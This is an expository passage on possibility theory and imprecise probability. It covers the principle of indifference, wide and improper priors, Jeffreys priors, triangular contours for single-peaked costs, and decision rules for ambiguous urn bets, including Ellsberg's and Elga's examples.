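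The first transformation sends 0.2 to 0.8, and the second sends it to 0.4. If the first leaves the density unchanged, x is as likely to be below 0.2 as above 0.8. If the second also leaves it unchanged, x is as likely to be below 0.2 as above 0.4. So x is equally likely to be above 0.8 and above 0.4, which means the probability that it lies between 0.4 and 0.8 is 0. The same argument gives other ranges probability 0 for other starting points, because the second transformation gives a smaller result than the first at every point. Together these ranges cover the whole interval, so the density is 0 everywhere and cannot integrate to 1.

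Both transformations leave the constant contour unchanged, as does every other one-to-one transformation of the interval onto itself. No other contour has this property, because if two values had different degrees of possibility, a transformation that exchanged them would change the contour.

A probabilist may object that the second transformation is artificial. If x is the share of water, 1 − x is the share of wine, but nobody measures the contents of a glass by 1 − √(2x − x²). That is a good reason to ignore the transformation when x is known to be a share of water. But the proof concerns a person who knows only the range of x and so cannot tell which scales have a physical meaning.

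Jaynes (1973), in *The well-posed problem*, proposed that every circumstance a problem leaves unspecified defines an invariance that the solution must have. He used this idea to obtain definite answers to geometrical puzzles. In the same paper he conceded that it may be better to regard the wine and water problem as "overdetermined", because its group of invariances is too large for any solution to satisfy. In his last book (2003), he omits the concession and says that "complete initial ignorance" is too vague to define a mathematical problem. Norton calls this circular, since the only sign of vagueness is that Jaynes's method fails. Jaynes's later position is reasonable as a limit on the method's scope, but it means that his distributions represent partial rather than complete ignorance. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen regards it as "clearly settled" that the principle of indifference does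 not fix unique probabilities.

### Very wide distributions

In Bayesian statistics, a prior distribution expresses an opinion about a quantity before the data arrive. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood (the probability of the data given each value of the quantity) and rescaling the result to total 1 gives the posterior distribution. Statisticians often choose a very wide prior and hope that its exact shape will not matter. For a quantity that might be positive or negative, a common choice is a normal distribution with mean 0 and a large standard deviation.

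With a standard deviation of 1000, this prior gives a probability of only about 0.008 to the range from −10 to 10, and about 0.92 to the quantity being more than 100 away from 0. Widening the distribution makes these strong opinions even stronger. With a standard deviation of 10,000, the range from −10 to 10 receives about 0.0008.

Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, illustrates the general point with drugs. Suppose the true mean effects of all drugs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 4 millimetres of mercury. Anyone who knows this can state the probability that a randomly chosen drug's effect lies between any two limits. Establishing such figures from experience would take dozens of true effects, perhaps thousands. Senn concludes that priors that carry little information about a parameter are "infinitely informative about themselves".

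The width can also reverse a conclusion. In the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, which *Approximation of improper priors* (2013) revisits, a statistician gives a probability of 1/2 to a quantity being exactly 0 and spreads the other half over a wide normal distribution. Suppose a measurement with a standard error of 1 gives 3. If the normal distribution has a standard deviation of 10, the probability of exactly 0 falls from 1/2 to about 0.10. If it has a standard deviation of 1000, the same measurement raises that probability from 1/2 to about 0.92. The wider distribution puts so little probability near 3 that the measurement is more likely if the quantity is exactly 0.

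In *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities*, the statistician Andrew Gelman discusses a published study of survey data in which 56% of the most attractive parents' children were girls, compared with 48% of other parents' children. After correcting the analysis, he takes the p-value to be about 0.2, which is weak evidence of a difference. Yet a uniform prior gives a 90% posterior probability that attractive parents really have more daughters. Known influences on the sex ratio, such as the mother's age, change the probability of a girl by less than half a percentage point, and a prior that reflects this lowers the posterior probability to around 60%.

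A reader of Gelman's post objected that 90% is correct if the survey is the only evidence, and that the lower figure comes only from adding information. Gelman told another reader that he would not bet at 9 to 1 on such a result, and that he expects claims of this kind to come true less than 90% of the time. The objection fails because the uniform prior is not neutral. Under that prior, a difference of 20 percentage points is as credible as one of 0.2, so large differences are far more probable than small ones, and a person without information has no grounds for believing that either.

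### Flat priors and Jeffreys priors

Extending the uniform density to the whole real line gives a flat prior. Its total is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution, and statisticians call such priors improper. Houssineau (2018), in *Parameter estimation with a class of outer probability measures*, treats the infinite total as a reason to give up additivity and assign credibility 1 to both an event and its opposite. Most Bayesians instead apply Bayes's rule to the flat prior as if it were a distribution. This often works. For example, a flat prior and one measurement with a normally distributed error give a posterior with a total of 1, centred on the measured value.

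A flat prior still depends on the scale. Harold Jeffreys removed this dependence in 1946 with a prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply, on average, the data distinguish a parameter value from its close neighbours. A change of scale multiplies the Fisher information by the square of the Jacobian. Its square root is therefore multiplied by the Jacobian, as a density should be, so the rule gives the same distribution on every scale.

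The Jeffreys prior for a coin's chance of heads θ is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). It gives a probability of about 0.20 to θ being below 0.1, twice as much as a uniform prior. The Jeffreys prior is constant for a parameter that shifts the data along the line, and proportional to 1/σ for a parameter σ that stretches them. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) warns that these last two priors are improper, so one must check that the posterior has a finite total.

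Berger (2025) reports that when a model has a single parameter, the Jeffreys prior gives essentially optimal answers by frequentist standards, which judge a method by its performance over repeated samples. It does less well with several parameters, and it gives the wrong degrees of freedom (a number that affects the width of an interval) for the mean of a normal distribution. Bernardo (2019) recommends reference priors, which depend only on the statistical model and the quantity of interest. He calls a method objective if its results depend only on the model and the data. Martin (2025) accepts that the construction is natural but objects that its posteriors are generally only approximately reliable.

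None of these claims requires the prior to describe a state of ignorance, and the Jeffreys prior is hard to interpret that way because it depends on the planned experiment. Suppose we plan to measure the ratio x in the glass. If the measurement error has the same size for every x, the Fisher information is constant and the prior is uniform on x, so the probability of at least as much water as wine is 2/3. If the error grows in proportion to x, the prior is proportional to 1/x and the probability is 1/2. The probability therefore depends on the choice of instrument even before anything is measured. In a model for medical data on paired organs, *Bayesian inference of risk differences for multi-group bilateral data* (2026) finds that the Jeffreys prior depends indirectly on the sample sizes.

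Independence of scale does not single out the Jeffreys prior either. *The General Formulation of Loss-Based Priors for Parameter Spaces* (2026) derives it as one member of a family of priors with this property, and the likelihood does not determine which member to use.

### Two statisticians and a ratio

Improper priors can also make two correct-looking calculations disagree. Mervyn Stone and Philip Dawid discovered these disagreements, called marginalisation paradoxes, in 1972. One of their first examples, which *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?* discusses, involves two exponential variables, such as the lifetimes of two kinds of lamp that fail at constant rates.

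Let θ be the average lifetime of the second kind of lamp divided by that of the first, and suppose that θ is either 1/2 or 2, with equal probability. One lamp of each kind burns out after the same length of time. The first statistician knows how long each lamp lasted and puts a flat prior on the failure rate of the second kind. Integrating over that rate gives a posterior proportional to θ/(θ + 1)³, so θ = 1/2 has probability 2/3. The second statistician knows only that the two lamps lasted equally long. The distribution of the ratio of their lifetimes does not involve the failure rate, so this statistician needs no prior for it. The posterior is proportional to θ/(θ + 1)², and θ = 1/2 has probability 1/2.

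The first statistician's result depends only on the ratio of the lifetimes, so any two equal lifetimes would have given the same result. It therefore seems that the second statistician should be able to adopt it without seeing the lifetimes. The two statisticians' results always agree when the priors are proper. In this example they also agree if the prior is proportional to one over the failure rate.

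*The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors* traces the error to the inference that, because the result is the same whatever the lifetimes, it also holds for someone who knows only their ratio. That inference averages over the unknown lifetimes, which may be invalid when the prior's total is infinite. This is a fair defence of improper priors as a formal system, though it does not make 2/3 a good answer. The lamps lasted equally long and the two hypotheses are symmetric, but a flat prior on the second kind's failure rate breaks that symmetry.

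### Four criteria for an objective prior

*Decoupling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties with possibility theory* (Hieu, Houssineau and colleagues, 2025) uses contours for unknown parameters and ordinary probabilities for random data. In *What should we update?*, Houssineau (2026) credits that paper with four criteria for an objective prior, which should be proper, obey the likelihood principle, be invariant under a change of parameter, and be coherent under partitioning. Houssineau proposes the constant contour as the candidate that meets all four.

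The constant contour clearly meets the last two conditions, because it stays constant on every scale and stays at 1 when alternatives are merged, as in the example of the man whose country is unknown. Norton proved that no probability density is invariant in this strong sense.

The constant contour also obeys the likelihood principle, which says that two experiments should lead to the same conclusion if their likelihoods are proportional. Suppose that 12 tosses of a coin produce 3 heads. The likelihood has the same shape whether the experimenter planned to toss 12 times or to stop at the third head. The Jeffreys prior differs between the two plans, and the posterior mean for the chance of heads is 0.27 under the first and 0.24 under the second. The constant contour is the same under both plans, and updating turns it into the likelihood divided by its largest value, so the conclusion is the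 same.

Properness guarantees less for a contour than for a probability distribution. A proper probability distribution gives a well-defined posterior for practically all data. A contour is proper if its supremum is 1, which is true of every contour by definition. For its posterior to be well defined, the contour multiplied by the likelihood must also be bounded, a condition that Hieu and colleagues assume on their conference poster. A single measurement from a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation violates this condition. If the mean equals the measured value, the likelihood grows without limit as the standard deviation shrinks towards 0, so there is no largest value to divide by.

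Houssineau also claims that the constant contour avoids the marginalisation paradoxes. This holds in the lamp example. The possibilistic rule maximises the likelihood over the unknown failure rate instead of integrating over it. The result is proportional to θ/(θ + 1)², the same as the second statistician obtains from the ratio alone. Both analyses give θ = 1/2 and θ = 2 a possibility of 1.

Another example goes the other way and shows that the general claim is too strong. Two measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance are 0 and 2. Two people each start from a constant contour. The one who knows both measurements finds a variance of 1 most possible, while the one who knows only that they differ by 2 finds a variance of 2 most possible. Yet the first person's contour for the variance depends on the measurements only through their difference, and the distribution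 of that difference depends only on the variance. Stone and Dawid found the same kind of disagreement, and here a flat prior on the mean would have avoided it. The conflict is milder than the one over the lamps, because each person still gives the other's preferred variance a possibility above 0.8, and two upper limits can differ without contradicting each other.

The list of criteria also omits reliability over repeated samples, which is the main advantage that defenders claim for Jeffreys and reference priors. Houssineau concedes that the uncertainty described by the updated contour "remains subjective", and recommends Martin's method for converting the contour into one with a guaranteed error rate. That method uses the probabilities of data that the experiment could have produced but did not. The two plans for tossing the coin can then lead to different conclusions again, so the converted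 contour no longer automatically obeys the likelihood principle. Martin (2023) investigates how a possibilistic method might recover the principle, "or something close to it".

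## A cost with a known range and most likely value: upper probabilities under partial knowledge

In the examples of the unknown country and the glass of wine and water, people know only a list or a range. People usually know a little more, and the extra information lowers the contour below 1 for some possibilities. Suppose a building manager has to budget for a repair that will cost between 0 and 10, in thousands of pounds. If she knows only this range, her contour is 1 from 0 to 10 and 0 elsewhere. A cost of at least 9 then has an upper probability of 1 and a lower probability of 0.

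Now suppose she also knows that the distribution of such costs has a single peak at 4, so that the density never falls on the way up to 4 and never rises after it. Dubois and Prade think an expert is more likely to be able to supply the peak than the mean or the median, because the peak is the value that occurs most often. The contour for this information is a triangle:

π(x) = x/4 for x from 0 to 4, and π(x) = (10 − x)/6 for x from 4 to 10.

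Among costs of at least 9, the most possible is 9 itself, so the upper probability falls from 1 to π(9) = 1/6.

An analyst who wanted a single distribution might have assumed a uniform one, which gives a probability of 0.1 that the repair will cost at least 9. A triangular density, with the same shape as the contour but an area of 1, gives about 0.017, a sixth as much. Both distributions fit what the manager knows (the uniform one counts as single-peaked because its density never rises as the cost moves away from 4), and nothing she knows supports one probability over the other.

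The contour can also allow for doubt about the peak. If the peak may lie anywhere from 3 to 5, each cost's possibility is its maximum over the corresponding triangles. This possibility is 1 from 3 to 5, and π(9) rises to 1/5. If the peak could be at 9 or above, the upper probability would be 1 again. Dubois, Prade and Smets (2001), in *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory*, use the same kind of maximum to merge two bodies of statistics when the amount of data behind each is unknown.

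### Why the triangle covers every single-peaked distribution

The figure of 1/6 is an upper probability only if the credal set of the triangular contour contains every distribution with the given range and peak. Dubois, Foulloy, Mauris and Prade proved this for symmetric distributions in *Probability-Possibility Transformations, Triangular Fuzzy Sets, and Probabilistic Inequalities* (2004). It also holds without symmetry, and Dubois and Prade describe the result as a special case of an inequality Gauss published in 1823.

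Let F(x) be the probability that the cost is at most x. Below 4 the density never falls, so the slope of F never falls either. F is therefore convex there and lies on or below the straight line between any two of its points in that range. Above 4 the density never rises, so F is concave and lies on or above such lines.

For any α between 0 and 1, the triangular contour is at most α for costs up to 4α and for costs of 10 − 6α or more. By the test for membership of a credal set, it is enough to show that these two tails together have a probability of at most α.

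For the lower tail, draw the line from F(0) = 0 to F(4). At 4α its height is αF(4), so convexity gives

P(cost ≤ 4α) ≤ αF(4).

For the upper tail, draw the line from F(4) to F(10) = 1. At 10 − 6α its height is αF(4) + (1 − α), and F is at least this high, so

P(cost ≥ 10 − 6α) ≤ α(1 − F(4)).

The two limits add up to α, which completes the proof. If the cost has a positive probability of being exactly 4, that probability belongs to neither tail, so the total is even smaller.

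The upper bound of 1/6 on the probability that the cost is at least 9 cannot be lowered, because the uniform distribution between 4 and 10 is single-peaked in the same sense and makes that probability exactly 1/6.

The limit depends on the assumption of a single peak, which a repair cost may well violate. If the builder can patch a roof for about 4 but sometimes has to replace it for about 9.5, the costs have two peaks. If 30% of cases need replacement, the probability of a cost of at least 9 is 0.3, well above the limit. A manager who suspects this should keep the contour that uses only the range, or build one from other information.

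### Contours from a mean and a standard deviation

The manager might know the mean and standard deviation from past invoices instead of the peak. Suppose they are 5 and 2. Chebyshev's inequality says that a quantity lies k or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/k². A cost of 9 is two standard deviations above the mean, so its possibility is 1/4. If the distribution is also symmetric and single-peaked, the Camp–Meidel inequality lowers the limit to 1/(2.25k²), which is 1/9 here. *Distribution-Free Possibility Modelling of Poor Sensor Information* (Mauris, Lasserre and Foulloy, 2000) builds contours from both inequalities for sensors that supply too little information to identify a distribution.

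Mauris and colleagues also propose a lower contour, which would give a cost of 9 a possibility of 0.086. It covers only four families of distributions: normal, double exponential, triangular and uniform. It also drops to 0 beyond 3.2 standard deviations, although a double exponential distribution still has about 1% of its probability there. They accept this as a compromise between covering more distributions and giving more informative limits. The compromise may be reasonable for a sensor whose errors are well understood, but the figure of 0.086 depends on the choice of families, much as a single probability depends on the choice of distribution.

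### What the contour leaves out

The credal set of the triangular contour contains every single-peaked distribution with the right peak and range. It also contains some distributions with two peaks, such as the one that gives a cost of 4 a probability of 2/3 and a cost of 8 a probability of 1/3. This distribution is in the set because the probability of 8 does not exceed π(8) = 1/3.

Some of the contour's limits are therefore higher than they need to be. For a cost between 8 and 9, the upper probability is π(8) = 1/3. But if the density never rises after 4, its average between 8 and 9 cannot exceed its average between 4 and 9. The range from 4 to 9 is five times as long, so the probability of a cost between 8 and 9 is at most 1/5. Finding this sharper limit requires working with the single-peaked distributions directly, which is harder than reading a value off the triangular contour.

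Lower probabilities are often 0, because the probability interval a contour gives an event must start at 0 or end at 1. A cost of at most 9 has a lower probability of 5/6, and a cost between 3 and 6 has one of 1/4. A cost of at least 5 has a lower probability of 0, because the most possible cost, 4, lies outside that range. This zero is reasonable, because a distribution concentrated tightly around 4 fits everything the manager knows and gives costs above 5 almost no probability.

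The same restriction on intervals prevents a contour from recording a precise probability other than 0 or 1, as Destercke and Dubois (2014) note in *Special Cases*. Suppose the manager learns that exactly 40% of such repairs cost at most 4. The second inequality in the proof then limits the probability of a cost of at least 9 to (1 − 0.4)/6 = 0.1. No contour can express this new information fully. The same is true of knowing the median, which fixes a probability at 1/2. Baudrit and Dubois (2006), in *Practical representations of incomplete probabilistic knowledge*, therefore compare contours with alternatives such as pairs of cumulative distributions, and discuss which to use when the mean, the peak or the median is known.

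### When the whole distribution is known

Suppose now that the manager has enough records to know that the cost follows exactly the triangular density with its peak at 4. The probability-to-possibility transform, which turned the fair die into the vacuous contour, gives each cost the total probability of all costs whose density is no higher than its own.

Costs of 2/3 and 9 have the same density, one-sixth of the peak. Costs up to 2/3 and costs from 9 upwards have densities no higher than this. The possibility of 9 is the total probability of these two ranges, about 0.011 + 0.017 = 0.028, or exactly 1/36. The triangular contour gave 9 a possibility of 1/6, and the same calculation for any other cost shows that the new contour is the square of the triangular one.

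Under the transform, the costs with a possibility of at least 0.1 run from about 1.3 to 8.1, which is the shortest interval that contains the cost with probability 0.9. Under the triangular contour, which has to cover every single-peaked distribution, the corresponding interval runs from 0.4 to 9.4. Dubois and colleagues recommend the transform for reporting all such intervals at once, without choosing a level such as 95%.

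Dubois and Hüllermeier (2006), in *Comparing Probability Measures Using Possibility Theory*, use the transform to compare how spread out two distributions are. They sort each distribution's probabilities from largest to smallest before applying it. If one contour is nowhere higher than the other, its distribution is at least as concentrated, and they prove that its entropy is no higher. If the contours cross, this method doesn't rank the distributions, although entropy still does.

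The transform loses information because it turns known variability into limits on an unknown probability. Under the known density, a cost of at least 9 has probability 1/60, while the contour only limits it to between 0 and 1/36. The loss is much greater for a cost of at most 4, whose probability was 0.4 and may now be anything from 0 to 1. Dubois and colleagues reply that inverting the transform recovers the original distribution. This is true for someone who knows how the contour arose, and therefore that the density is equal at the two ends of each interval. But that condition is not part of the contour, so a person who reads the contour as a set of upper probabilities doesn't have it.

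Dividing every probability by the largest one seems simpler and also gives a highest value of 1, but it can give an event a possibility below its probability. This doesn't happen with the triangular density, where division returns the triangular contour. Dubois and Prade show the failure with three states that have probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Division gives the last two states a possibility of 1/3 each, so the possibility of the pair is also 1/3, which is below its probability of 0.4. The transform gives both states 0.4.

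Probabilities from a person's betting odds may need more caution than recorded frequencies, because equal odds can reflect either known randomness or ignorance. Dubois and colleagues therefore look for the least informative state of belief that could have produced the odds. For the same three probabilities, this gives the contour 1, 0.6, 0.6.

### Choosing one distribution to represent a contour

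The manager may need a single distribution, for instance because her budgeting software requires one. In 2026 Martin proposed choosing a member of the credal set that meets every limit in the membership test exactly, so that for every α, the costs with possibility at most α have probability exactly α. He calls such a distribution an inner probabilistic approximation. Martin and Patel explain that finding one amounts to running the probability-to-possibility transform in reverse, using the contour to rank the states.

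For the triangular contour, the condition requires the cost to lie between 4α and 10 − 6α with probability 1 − α. It leaves open how to divide the remaining α between the low costs and the high ones. Dividing it in any fixed proportion gives a density that is constant below 4 and constant above it, and these densities differ widely depending on the proportion.

| Distribution that meets the condition | Cost at most 4 | Cost at least 9 |
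|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Each tail has probability α/2 | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Uniform from 0 to 10 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Uniform from 4 to 10 | 0 | 0.167 |

For a cost of at least 9, these approximations give every probability from 0 to 1/6, the same interval the contour gave. Martin recommends dividing the probability equally between the tails, which gives 0.083. One of his reasons is that equal division agrees with the principle of indifference, the rule that caused trouble in the example of the man's country. His other reason is stronger, but it applies to contours computed from data. With large samples, only a division that approaches equality gives the normal distribution that standard methods also produce.

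An older proposal, Philippe Smets's pignistic probability, spreads the probability evenly over each interval instead of placing it at the ends. Under it, the probability of a cost of at least 9 is only about 0.009. The distribution is more concentrated around the peak, and its probabilities do not reach the limits.

When the contour comes from data, Martin's approximations give the intervals obtained by cutting it at a level α a probability of exactly 1 − α, and these intervals keep their guaranteed error rate over repeated samples. For one measurement with a normally distributed error of known size, his method gives the same normal distribution that a flat prior would give, without using a prior.

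But a distribution that matches the contour for one question may not match it for another. Suppose the manager asks how far the cost will be from 4. The contour gives a difference of at least 3 an upper probability of 1/2, since π(7) = 1/2. The distribution with equal tails gives it only 0.375. The uniform distribution from 4 to 10 gives it 1/2, but rules out every cost below 4. Martin finds the same problem with 25 simulated compass directions. A distribution that matched the contour for the average direction also matched it for the cosine of that angle. For the cosine of one and a half times the angle, though, it was overconfident because it put too much probability on the intervals. He advises first working out the contour for the quantity of interest, then approximating that contour.

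When the data are counts, the contour has jumps. Martin and Patel prove that the approximation must then put positive probability on single points, even if the unknown quantity can vary continuously. In an example with 60 trials and an estimated success rate of 0.6, these points receive 97% of the probability. The method still has an exact guarantee for intervals cut from the contour, but the distribution is hard to interpret as anyone's beliefs about the success rate.

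The method does not help a manager who knows only the range. Every cost between 0 and 10 then has possibility 1, so no distribution on that range can assign probability 1/2 to the costs with possibility at most 1/2. Martin and Patel use a weaker condition that applies only at levels the contour takes. The only such level here is 1, and every distribution on the range meets the condition.

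## An urn of unknown composition: betting and choosing under ignorance

A manager who knows only the range of a cost may still have to accept or refuse a builder's quote. Economists and philosophers study such choices with simple bets. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A ticket for one of the urns names a colour and pays 100 units if a ball drawn at random from that urn is that colour.

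Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, put choices like these to colleagues, including several leading decision theorists. Most preferred a ticket for the known urn whether the winning colour was red or black. A few preferred the unknown urn for both colours. No single distribution explains either pattern. Anyone who prefers the known urn for both colours must give red and black each a probability below 1/2 in the unknown urn, so the two would add up to less than 1. Ellsberg nevertheless calls the behaviour "deliberate and orderly".

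The vacuous contour gives possibility 1 to every number of red balls from 0 to 100. If the urn holds k red balls, a ticket on red has an expected payoff of k. Over the credal set, the expected payoff therefore ranges from a lower expectation of 0 to an upper expectation of 100. In the known urn, both are 50. A uniform distribution over the 101 possible mixes gives the ticket an expected payoff of 50 in the unknown urn too, so it provides no reason to prefer either urn.

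### A distribution over the possible mixes

A Bayesian can distinguish the two urns in the same way as the tested and untested coins, by using a second-order distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible chances of drawing red. Suppose someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. In the known urn, the probability of two reds is 1/4. In the unknown urn, it is (k/100)² if k of the 100 balls are red, which averages 0.335 over the 101 equally probable mixes. A ticket that pays 100 for two reds is worth 25 for the known urn and 33.5 for the unknown one.

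This does not justify the common preference about a single draw, though, because the second-order distribution gives red a probability of 1/2 on that draw, so the Bayesian must call the preference a mistake.

The figure of 0.335 also depends on which cases one treats as equally probable, as in the example of the two face-down cards. If every way of colouring the 100 individual balls is equally probable, the probability of two reds is 0.2525, hardly more than in the known urn. The vacuous contour requires no such choice, but it allows any probability from 0 to 1 for two reds, so it gives a buyer little help with the price.

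### Expected payoffs from a contour

Calculating lower and upper expectations is straightforward for any contour on a finite state space. List a ticket's possible payoffs in increasing order, x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. The holder is sure of x₁, gains a further x₂ − x₁ if the payoff is at least x₂, and so on. Multiplying each step by the probability of reaching it gives the ordinary expected payoff. The Choquet expectation, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, uses the same sum with a measure that need not be additive:

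lower expectation = x₁ + (x₂ − x₁) × N(payoff ≥ x₂) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁) × N(payoff ≥ xₙ).

Replacing the necessity N with the possibility Π gives the upper expectation.

Under the earlier contour of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 on the states a, b and c, the necessity of {a, b} is 0.8 and that of {b} is 0. A ticket that pays 60 in state a, 100 in b and nothing in c therefore has a lower expectation of 60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0 = 48. Its upper expectation is 60 × 1 + 40 × 0.6 = 84.

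These are the smallest and largest expected payoffs in the credal set. Each distribution in it puts a weight of 0.4 on a, divides another 0.4 between a and b in any proportion, and divides the remaining 0.2 among a, b and c in the same way. Giving each weight to the worst-paying state it can go to yields 0.4 × 60 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.2 × 0 = 48. Giving each to the best-paying state yields 0.4 × 60 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 84.

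The vacuous contour puts a weight of 1 on the whole state space. The lower expectation is then the ticket's lowest payoff and the upper expectation is its highest, so the payoffs in between don't affect either one.

### Rules for choosing

A pair of expectations determines a choice only with a decision rule. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* sets out several rules for credal sets. Suppose a person can choose a ticket on red from the unknown urn, a ticket on black from the same urn, or a sure payment of 40.

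The worst-case rule is to choose the option with the highest lower expectation. Both tickets have a lower expectation of 0, so a person who follows this rule takes the 40. That person also prefers the known urn for either colour, as most of Ellsberg's colleagues did. Under a vacuous contour the rule is as cautious as Minimax, so even a sure payment of 1 beats the ticket. The rule can also rank a ticket no higher than an inferior one. If the urn might contain yellow balls too, tickets on red and on "red or black" both have a lower expectation of 0, although the second never pays less and sometimes pays more. One could add a ban on such inferior tickets, but Chandler considers this somewhat ad hoc.

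The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted average of the best and worst cases. With a weight of α on the upper expectation, each ticket is worth 100α. A person whose α is 0.3 values it at 30 and takes the sure 40. A person whose α is above 0.5 prefers the unknown urn for both colours, like the minority among Ellsberg's colleagues. The weight reflects the person's attitude to ignorance, not any information about the urn. If α is exactly 0.5, the ticket is worth 50, the same as under a uniform distribution. With the same α, a ticket on one of three colours in unknown proportions is also worth 50, but a uniform distribution would make it worth about 33.

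A more permissive rule, maximality, rejects an option only if some alternative has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in the credal set. The vacuous credal set contains every point mass, so the alternative must pay more in every state. None of the three options pays more than another in every state, so all three are permissible. The rule also permits any price between 0 and 100 for a ticket on red. It allows both the choices that Ellsberg observed and the opposite ones.

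The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits only options that are best under at least one distribution in the credal set. This excludes the sure 40, because if red has probability p, the tickets are worth 100p and 100(1 − p), and at least one of these is 50 or more. The worst-case rule therefore selects an option that E-admissibility forbids. A cautious person may accept this, because only the sure payment guarantees 40 whatever the mix.

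| Way of choosing | Permissible options |
|---|---|
| Uniform distribution | Either ticket |
| Worst case | The sure 40 |
| Hurwicz's weighting, α = 0.3 | The sure 40 |
| Hurwicz's weighting, α = 0.7 | Either ticket |
| E-admissibility | Either ticket |
| Maximality | All three |

### Sure losses and separate prices

The best-known argument for single distributions comes from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who measured a person's beliefs by the prices they set for bets. In the game that Dubois describes in *The limited expressiveness of single probability measures*, a gambler names a price for a ticket on each state, and a banker sells the tickets at those prices. If the banker finds the prices too low, the two switch roles and the gambler has to sell.

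Suppose the gambler prices the tickets on red and black at 60 each. Buying both costs the gambler 120 and brings in 100, a loss of 20 whichever colour comes up. If the prices are 30 each, the banker swaps roles with the gambler, buys both tickets for 60 and receives 100, so the gambler loses 40. Only prices that add up to 100 avoid a sure loss, and dividing them by 100 gives a probability distribution.

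The vacuous contour would fail this test if its upper or lower probabilities served as de Finetti's prices. Upper probabilities would make the gambler pay 200 for the pair of tickets, and lower probabilities would make them sell the pair for nothing. But de Finetti's argument requires a person to be willing to buy or sell at the same price. Walley's theory drops this requirement and treats the lower expectation as the most a person will pay and the upper expectation as the least they will accept. A person with a vacuous contour will pay nothing for a ticket on red and will not sell one for less than 100.

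Separate buying and selling prices rule out a sure loss for any finite collection of tickets. Under any distribution in the credal set, every ticket the person buys is worth at least its price, and every ticket they sell is worth at most its price. Their total expected gain is therefore at least 0, which would be impossible if they lost in every state.

This seems to answer the charge of sure loss completely, although a person who trades only at such extreme prices will hardly ever trade. When a bet is unavoidable, Dubois follows Smets in separating what a person knows from how they bet. Smets's pignistic probability sets the betting prices, here 50 for each ticket. Ignorance and a known even chance then lead to the same prices, so under this solution the person no longer prefers the known urn.

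### Two bets in succession

Avoiding sure losses is not enough if a person can still pass up a sure gain. Elga (2010) bases an argument against credal sets on this point in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. The bets in his argument can be on any uncertain proposition, such as that the next ball from the unknown urn is red.

- Bet A loses 10 if the ball is red and wins 15 if it is black.
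- Bet B wins 15 if the ball is red and loses 10 if it is black.

A person who cares only about money can accept or refuse Bet A and then, immediately afterwards, Bet B. They know in advance that they will get both offers and learn nothing about the ball in between. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of 5, so Elga holds that no rational person would refuse both. For someone with a precise probability p for red, at least one bet is always favourable, since Bet A is favourable if p is below 0.6 and Bet B if p is above 0.4. But if p may lie anywhere from 0 to 1, either bet considered alone could be unfavourable, and permissive rules allow the person to refuse each in turn.

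Elga considers several repairs. A person could bet according to the midpoint of the interval, but a precise betting price seems as hard to justify as the precise probability they were trying to avoid. They could narrow the interval after refusing Bet A, but refusing a bet is not evidence about the ball. A rule could instead require them to choose a consistent sequence of actions. They may then refuse Bet B if it is the only offer, but not after refusing Bet A, even though the stakes of Bet B are the same in both cases.

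The worst-case rule needs none of these repairs if the person thinks ahead. After taking Bet A, they can take Bet B and be sure of 5, or refuse it and risk losing 10, so they will take it. After refusing Bet A, they will also refuse Bet B, because taking it could lose them 10 and refusing it loses nothing. The choice about Bet A is therefore between a sure 5 and 0, so they take both bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his original criticism does not apply to the rule, even for a person with the widest possible interval. He objects instead that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

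Chandler proves the result for the worst-case rule. His proof assumes that people are certain they will choose rationally later, keep the same beliefs about the proposition, and remember what they did. He also shows that, under these assumptions, E-admissibility and maximality still allow a person to refuse both bets, a consequence Levi accepted. Elga's argument therefore counts against permissive rules, and only for those who share his judgement that refusing both bets is irrational.

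Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, rejects the solution based on thinking ahead. In her example, a person with no precise probability for rain in London on a distant New Year's Day might accept a price of 45 cents for a one-dollar ticket on rain on one occasion and refuse it on another. If people with imprecise beliefs typically choose on a whim, they cannot predict how they will respond to Bet B. This is a serious problem for the worst-case rule as a description of behaviour, but less so for someone who adopts the rule as a policy, because the rule makes their later choice predictable. The choices Ellsberg observed also suggest that betting without a precise probability can be quite steady.

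Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, defends another rule that gives the intuitive answer for these two bets, but then constructs a more elaborate series of bets that is harder for supporters of credal sets to handle.

### Valuing a ticket in stages

Thinking ahead is simplest when valuing a ticket step by step gives the same result as valuing it all at once. Ordinary expected payoffs have this property. Giang (2012) investigates which rules have it under complete ignorance in *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief*.

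Hurwicz's weighting can give the same ticket two values, depending on whether the holder calculates in one step or two. Suppose an urn contains red, black and yellow balls in unknown numbers, and a ticket pays 100 if a yellow ball is drawn. With α = 0.5, the ticket is worth 50. Now suppose someone will first announce whether the ball is red. If it is, the ticket is worth 0. If it is not, the holder is still ignorant about black and yellow, so the ticket is worth 50. Before the announcement, the ticket will therefore be worth either 0 or 50, and applying the same weighting to those two values gives 25.

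Giang proves that, under some conditions of continuity and consistency, only rules with a fixed anchor avoid the problem. If a ticket's payoffs lie on both sides of the anchor, its value is the anchor. If they all lie above the anchor, its value is the lowest payoff, and if they all lie below, its value is the highest. With an anchor of 30, the ticket on yellow is worth 30 with or without the announcement. The worst-case rule is the special case where the anchor is at the bottom of the payoff scale. But an anchored rule can be crude. With the same anchor of 30, a ticket that pays 0 or 100 and one that pays 29 or 100 are both worth 30.

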